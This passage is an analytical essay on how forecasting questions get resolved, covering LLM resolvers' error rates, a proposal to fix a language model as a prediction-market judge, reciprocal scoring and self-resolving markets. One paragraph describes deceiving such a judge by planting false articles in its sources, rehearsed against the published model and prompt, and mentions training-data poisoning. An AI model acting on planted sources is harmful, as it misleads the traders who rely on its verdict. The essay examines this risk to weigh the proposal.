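FutureSearch checked these answers by hiring an expert forecaster to carefully resolve a random 100 of the questions. The system had made four mistakes: one false yes, one false no, and two answers to questions it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly higher than four in 100 because their method starts by assuming that any error rate is equally likely, which in effect adds an imaginary error and success to the sample.

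The expert thought three of the 100 questions should be annulled, all because the data they relied on were unavailable. By the same method, this implies that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of about 4% with roughly 8% on Metaculus, but the interval for their figure extends to 8.4%, so it is uncertain whether their rate is lower. Metaculus also asks about events years away, which gives sources more time to disappear. A separate group of forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12, about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

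All of this treats one expert's answers as the truth. If a second expert had resolved the same 100 questions, the results would have shown how many of the four errors were questions on which experts disagree. At the average of 13 minutes per question, that would have taken about 22 hours, compared with about 325 hours to resolve all 1,499 by hand.

The resolver's mistakes are systematic. Its agents struggle with databases that require filling in a form and with events too obscure for anyone to have reported. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents wrongly concluded from the lack of search results that it hadn't happened. When all three agents make the same mistake, the question never goes to the tiebreaker. All five annulments came from Claude, and Gemini alone would not have annulled anything.

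Gemini 3 Pro also took part in the test as a forecaster and came first, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5 (lower is better). It would have gained an unfair advantage if it misread a question the same way when forecasting and resolving, but this can hardly explain the whole lead. With about 2% of questions resolved incorrectly, Gemini would have had to give the wrong answer a probability of around 90% every time, while GPT-5 gave it around 10%.

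### What a 5% error rate does to a score

Take a forecaster who gives 90% to the likelier side of every question, and is right 90% of the time. Her expected Brier score is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Now suppose the resolver reverses 5% of the answers at random. The declared answer agrees with her in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases, and her expected score becomes

0.86 × 0.1² + 0.14 × 0.9² = 0.122.

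Her score is about a third worse, though her forecasts are the same. The same calculation for other forecasters who are equally well calibrated shows that the best forecasters' scores worsen the most.

| Probability given to the likelier side | True Brier score | Score with 5% of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 |

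The score of someone who always says 50% doesn't change, but a nearly perfect forecaster's score becomes almost six times as bad. The gap between the 70% and 90% forecasters shrinks from 0.12 to 0.096. If the scores vary by the same amount in both cases, an evaluator would need about 56% more questions to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

The errors also reward underconfidence. The 90% forecaster would get a slightly better score, 0.120, by reporting 86%, because that is the chance that the resolver will agree with her. A model trained on such answers would learn to be underconfident.

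FutureSearch's resolver probably does less harm than this. Only two of its four errors reversed an answer, and with 2% of answers reversed, the 90% forecaster would score 0.103. The other two errors were missed annulments, which meant forecasters were scored on questions that should not have counted.

Errors that mostly run in one direction would be worse, because they favour forecasters who lean the same way. The models in FutureSearch's test gave Yes an average probability of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Most of this gap came from the models overestimating how likely events were. The resolver could have added to it by missing events that did happen, but the expert found only one such miss in 100.

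### Three models are little better than one

FutureSearch's 95% accuracy applies to questions that its own agents had selected as easy to resolve. Kota tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 questions that people had written for Kalshi, and compared their answers with Kalshi's rulings. The three models were much weaker than the best models available now. They all received the same search results and could not search for more. Each was right on 81% to 82% of the questions, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right on 83.4%.

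The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. Some of the overlap must come from the shared search results, since the models can't find an answer that isn't in the evidence. Accuracy was 93% on sports questions and 58% on questions about companies.

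When each model could read the other two's reasoning and revise its own answer, accuracy fell to 76%, below that of any single model. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident but mistaken reasoning from the others. The same could happen to token holders who argue on Discord before they vote, though nobody has measured it.

On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. That implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest. Kota suggests automatically settling the questions where the models agree with high confidence and sending the others to people. If those people never made a mistake, overall accuracy would be 99%, but they would have to handle more than half of the questions.

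Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed and that had since resolved. They told the models to find each answer using only information from before the decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88% and GPT-4o in 78%.

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. If the token holders were wrong about Strategy, a model that agreed with them would be wrong too. The sample is also easier than it sounds, because Wen and colleagues included every contract with at least one challenge. Under Polymarket's procedure, a contract with a single challenge never reaches a vote, because traders accept the second proposal. Disputes as hard as the Iran contract may be a small part of the 259. A web search can also turn up later articles, so a model told to ignore them might still have seen the result.

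### Writing the judge into the contract

Hall proposes choosing a language model as the judge before trading starts. The contract's creator would specify the exact model version, the prompt and the sources the model may consult, and record them on a blockchain, where nobody can alter them. Traders could inspect the judge and stay away if they didn't like it. On the day of resolution, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

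Hall advises blockchain start-ups and works with the research lab of a16z, an investment firm whose funds invest in digital assets. The firm's crypto arm, a16z crypto, published the essay. Hall and the firm could profit if prediction markets grew, which is a reason to examine the proposal's weaknesses closely.

Using a fixed model as the judge removes the faults that traders complain of at UMA. The model holds no tokens or bets, and nobody can bribe it. Its standard also can't change between the forecast and the verdict, so the model itself introduces no judge drift.

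A model will still have quirks, such as a habit of answering No in unclear cases. Hall thinks this is tolerable because traders can learn the habit and allow for it: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." That is true for traders, but less so for people who read the price as a forecast. Suppose there is an even chance of a peace deal, and the model says yes to 70% of real deals and 2% of false ones. A well-informed market would then price Yes at

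0.7 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Every trader has been treated fairly, and a newspaper that reports a 36% chance of peace is wrong.

Predictability also requires the model to give the same answer each time. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 64% of the disputed contracts, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A contract would therefore have to specify how many times to run the model and how to combine the answers. Otherwise, someone could rerun the model until it gave the answer they wanted.

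Nobody can bribe the model, but people can try to deceive it by planting stories in the sources it reads. Hall acknowledges this risk and recommends using many sources so that no single one is decisive. However, publishing the judge in advance makes such an attack easier to prepare, because an attacker with access to the same model and prompt could privately test a hundred versions of a false article and publish the one that most reliably changed the verdict. Attackers could not rehearse like this with a human committee. Hall also mentions poisoning the model's training data, but that would happen long before the contract existed and would be much less certain to work.

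Like any frozen judge, the model would also become outdated. A blockchain can record which model was chosen but can't make a company keep running it, and a rule for replacing it would bring back the uncertainty about the judge. Even if the model were still running, its only information about recent events would come from its sources, and it would probably be easier to fool than the newer models available to attackers.

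Hall suggests starting with low-stakes contracts to find out which models and prompts are reliable, and expects people to keep deciding which models to trust and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. If people can overturn a model's verdict, traders have to predict both the verdict and whether it will be overturned, but if verdicts are final, the market pays out even when the model is obviously wrong. Kota's division of labour avoids part of this problem by fixing in advance which cases go to people, so nobody has to decide afterwards that the model was wrong.

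## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters when no outcome will arrive

Traders who disagree about a peace deal at least have an announcement to argue over. People who forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can't expect even that. If the answer is yes, nobody will be left to pay those who said so. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is p, reports r, and can collect a log score only if people survive. Her expected payment is

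(1 − p)·ln(1 − r),

which is highest when r is zero, whatever she believes.

A judge in 2100 would not help much. Survival is only about 1.05 times as likely with a 1% risk as with a 6% risk (0.99 ÷ 0.94), so the judge would still have little evidence about which figure was better. The forecaster would also have to wait more than 70 years to be paid. Karger and colleagues add that existential risk has "elusive proxies", so nearer events are a poor substitute.

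The effect of a policy that nobody has tried is hard to score for a different reason. Two ordinary forecasts, one for the case where the government adopts the policy and one for the case where it doesn't, would not measure that effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the example of a mask mandate in the covid pandemic. Suppose a mandate prevents a tenth of deaths, but the government imposes one only in a severe outbreak that would otherwise kill 400,000 people, and never in a mild one that kills 200,000. Accurate forecasts would then be 360,000 deaths with a mandate and 200,000 without, which would wrongly suggest that the mandate increases deaths. Policymakers want to know what would happen if they imposed the mandate tomorrow and changed nothing else, but nobody can observe the outcomes both with and without it.

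### Predicting the other group

Karger and colleagues propose to pay forecasters for predicting one another. Their method, reciprocal scoring, works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into groups that cannot communicate.
2. Every group receives the same question.
3. Members of each group share evidence and argue, and then each submits a forecast.
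4. The organiser finds each group's median forecast. A forecaster earns more the closer she is to the median of the other group.

The organiser can pay on the day the forecasts close, because nobody has to wait for an outcome. But the judges are other forecasters trying to guess what the first group will say, whereas Van Nostrand at least researched the claims herself when forecasters predicted her conclusions about the Industrial Revolution.

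The argument that this produces honest forecasts relies on a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their numbers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, none of them has a reason to change, because whoever does loses the prize.

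Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work. They can match her answer only by doing the work too, so 500 million is the only stable answer left. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, the choice people make when they must coordinate without talking. If every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

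The argument works only if forecasters believe that anyone who works hard enough will arrive at the same number, which is plausible for next month's oil price but much less so for extinction. It also depends on the prize rule. In the game, one diligent Anna is enough because everybody has to match her. Under the rule that organisers would actually use, she is one of perhaps a dozen people in a group, and a single forecast barely moves the group's median. Bob then has to believe that most of the other group is diligent, so the method depends heavily on recruiting people with good records.

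### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose outcomes would be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten figures for the end of the month, including the oil price, new covid cases in India and the temperature in New York. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes by getting close to the actual outcomes. The second competed to get close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people whose accuracy had put them in roughly the top 2% of earlier tournaments. The third group's prizes went to winners chosen at random.

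Scores are measured in standard deviations of the lottery group, and lower is better. The median score was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. The superforecasters themselves scored −0.87. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against the facts, and clearly better than no incentive. But with standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, the data are also consistent with reciprocal scoring losing half of outcome scoring's 0.19 advantage over the lottery.

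A second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, favoured outcome scoring (−0.61 against −0.51). I would give this result little weight, because the measure added up the squared distances between the true figure and all five points of a person's range, so anyone could improve their expected score by setting all five to the same number. People scored against the panel sometimes gave wider ranges. For Indian cases, their typical range was 65,000 to 197,000, compared with 74,000 to 158,000 for people scored on outcomes.

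The experiment was also an easy test of the theory, because participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel they knew to be better than themselves, on questions with plenty of past data. In the method's intended use, forecasters of equal standing have to predict each other's forecasts on questions where nobody has been proved right.

The second experiment came closer to this. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of covid, first under existing policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The forecasters had two weeks and worked alone for the first four days. The teams never communicated with each other, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home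 order, which would save more than 40,000 lives that year according to the pooled forecasts. They expected almost nothing from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine.

Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings. The evidence was weaker for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy, though real orders were often less strict than the one in the question.

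The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Other projections from 2020 were similarly low, so the method was not unusually inaccurate. But a forecaster who had foreseen the 2021 figure would have earned less, because that forecast would have been far from the other team's median.

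### The tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of this work, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change forecast catastrophes up to 2100 and many shorter-range events, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

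The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite payments for persuasion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because no outcome would prove them wrong. The format probably didn't help. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous users. About half of the specialists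 dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A follow-up project asked AI sceptics and people worried about AI to find questions that would resolve sooner and whose answers might reduce their disagreement. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected the most useful answer to narrow that gap by about one point.

The failure to converge is a problem for reciprocal scoring. If able, well-paid people can read each other's arguments for months and still give forecasts that differ by a factor of eight, diligent forecasters will not all reach the same answer. The panel's median then depends mainly on whom the organiser invited. To score well, a forecaster should report something near 3% if the panel is made up of AI specialists and 0.38% if it is made up of superforecasters, even though the forecaster's knowledge of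 AI is the same in both cases.

The tournament also found that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which could explain this result even if the lower estimates are no more trustworthy. When a group's median is low, this assumption leads people with low estimates to predict the group better than people with high estimates do, even if both know equally much about AI. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

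### What the shorter questions have shown

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four of these questions, which were about AI benchmarks. The first three concern scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

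| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. This is a reason to doubt superforecasters as the reference panel for questions about AI, though the four results amount to a single surprise, since faster general progress explains them all. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as green hydrogen and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

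Accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so it hasn't so far helped to decide whom to believe about the long-term questions. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the named judge, will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### Markets without an outcome

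The law professor Michael Abramowicz had earlier proposed that, for questions that facts don't settle, traders predict the judgment of a decision-maker who would later be drawn at random from a pool. The question might be whether a policy had been worth its cost. If the pool has ten officials and six would say yes, a share that pays $1 for a yes is worth 60 cents. Traders gain little from studying one official's quirks the way Mowshowitz studied Chen's, and bribing one official changes the chance of a yes by at most ten percentage points.

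Unlike a panel of fellow forecasters, the official has the benefit of hindsight, which makes the idea attractive for policies whose effects appear within a few years. For extinction, it has the same problem as any later verdict. The people in the pool can also share a prejudice, which choosing among them at random does not remove.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without the later judge. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with whatever she knows herself, and states a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last report takes the place of the outcome. The final few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid for moving the forecast towards the last report. If the previous trader reported a, she reports b, and the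 last report is z, she receives

z·ln(b/a) + (1 − z)·ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)].

Suppose the market opens at 50%. Ruth reports 60%, Sam lowers it to 55%, and several more traders follow before the market closes with a final report of 70%. Ruth receives 0.7 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.061. Sam, who moved the forecast away from the final report, loses about 0.026.

Because the market ends at random, traders don't know whether they will be scored. If the organiser wants 20 scored traders on average and five on the flat fee, the market should close with probability 1/25 after each report. Each trader then has about an 18% chance of being among the last five, who are paid the flat fee whatever they report, so she can't count on receiving it.

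Scoring each report against one made several traders later keeps traders from profiting by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first trader's evidence could support a forecast of either 49% or 99%, and it turns out to support 49%. The only trader after her has almost no information and will copy whatever she reports. If she is scored on how well her forecast matches that trader's, she gets −0.693 for honestly reporting 49%. If she claims 99%, the second trader believes her, they agree on a confident forecast, and her score rises to −0.055. With enough informed traders between her report and the one used to score it, their evidence outweighs her lie before the market closes.

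Srinivasan and colleagues show that each further trader multiplies the most she can shift the final report by 1 − δ or less, where δ measures how much the least informative trader knows. With δ = 0.1, 22 more traders are enough to reduce that limit tenfold. With δ = 0.01, it takes about 230. The proof also assumes that traders start from the same prior, reason perfectly, and hold evidence that is independent given the truth. On AI extinction, nearly everyone has read the same arguments, so a new trader may add almost nothing, and the tournament suggests that traders' priors differ too.

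*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is harsher about settling an ordinary market at its own final price, calling such a market a "bubble without a fundamental value". It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers paid traders based on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work, since the traders expected real outcomes when they placed their bets. The criticism applies less to Srinivasan and colleagues' design because of its random ending and flat fees, but they had not yet tested it on people, which they called the most important next step.

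### Private knowledge, conventions and shared errors

A forecaster scored against another group's forecasts may do best to ignore her private evidence. Suppose both groups start from a shared estimate of 300,000 deaths, and each forecaster then finds private evidence that should get half the weight in a new estimate. One forecaster's evidence points to 400,000, so she believes 350,000. She expects the other group's evidence to centre on 350,000 too, but members who report honestly will move only halfway there from 300,000, so her best report is about 325,000. The others can reason the same way about her group, which lowers her best report to 312,500, and further rounds of this reasoning bring everyone back to reporting 300,000.

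Karger and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters share no starting estimate and care about the truth as well as the prize. If forecasters do share a starting estimate, one who cares equally about the truth and the prize should report about 333,000. One who cares nine times as much about the prize should report about 309,000. A bigger prize may make forecasters work harder, but it also makes them hide more of what they find.

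Their practical reply is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it still has to convince the team, and large teams don't help when only one person could have the knowledge, such as an unpublished result from inside an AI company. Self-resolving markets handle this case better, because later traders can learn from that person's report.

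Of the 19 pandemic forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, seven admitted to sometimes reporting forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Three respondents thought they had information that the other team lacked, and four suspected the other team of bias.

Groups can also settle on a convention. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction is the sort of round number people could agree on without thinking, though nothing suggests that they did. Karger and colleagues would require visible contributions to the discussion and have outside judges reward good explanations. This brings back a judge, but one with the easier job of recognising work. They would also keep team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on a number. In a self-resolving market, if all traders repeat the same figure, only the first earns anything. The convention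 is still stable, because no trader gains by being the only one to abandon it, but everyone does better if all are honest.

The objection with the weakest reply is that forecasters can share an error. Scored against the superforecasters' panel, someone who gave AI a 40% chance of gold at the Olympiad would have done far worse than someone who gave it 2%. Even a question's format can cause a shared error. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Two panels using percentages could agree perfectly with each other, and so could two panels using odds, and reciprocal scoring would then give all four full marks. One of the Institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities.

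Choosing forecasters with good records reduces shared error only where those records are informative, and so far they have not been informative about long-term risk. Karger and colleagues also describe a variant in which forecasters predict the forecasts of several panels from opposing schools of thought. Someone who can predict both the worried specialists and the sceptics has at least understood the dispute, though the organiser still has to decide how much weight each school deserves. The tournament may show whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, since the Institute recorded both kinds of prediction and can compare them as the questions for 2030 and 2050 resolve.
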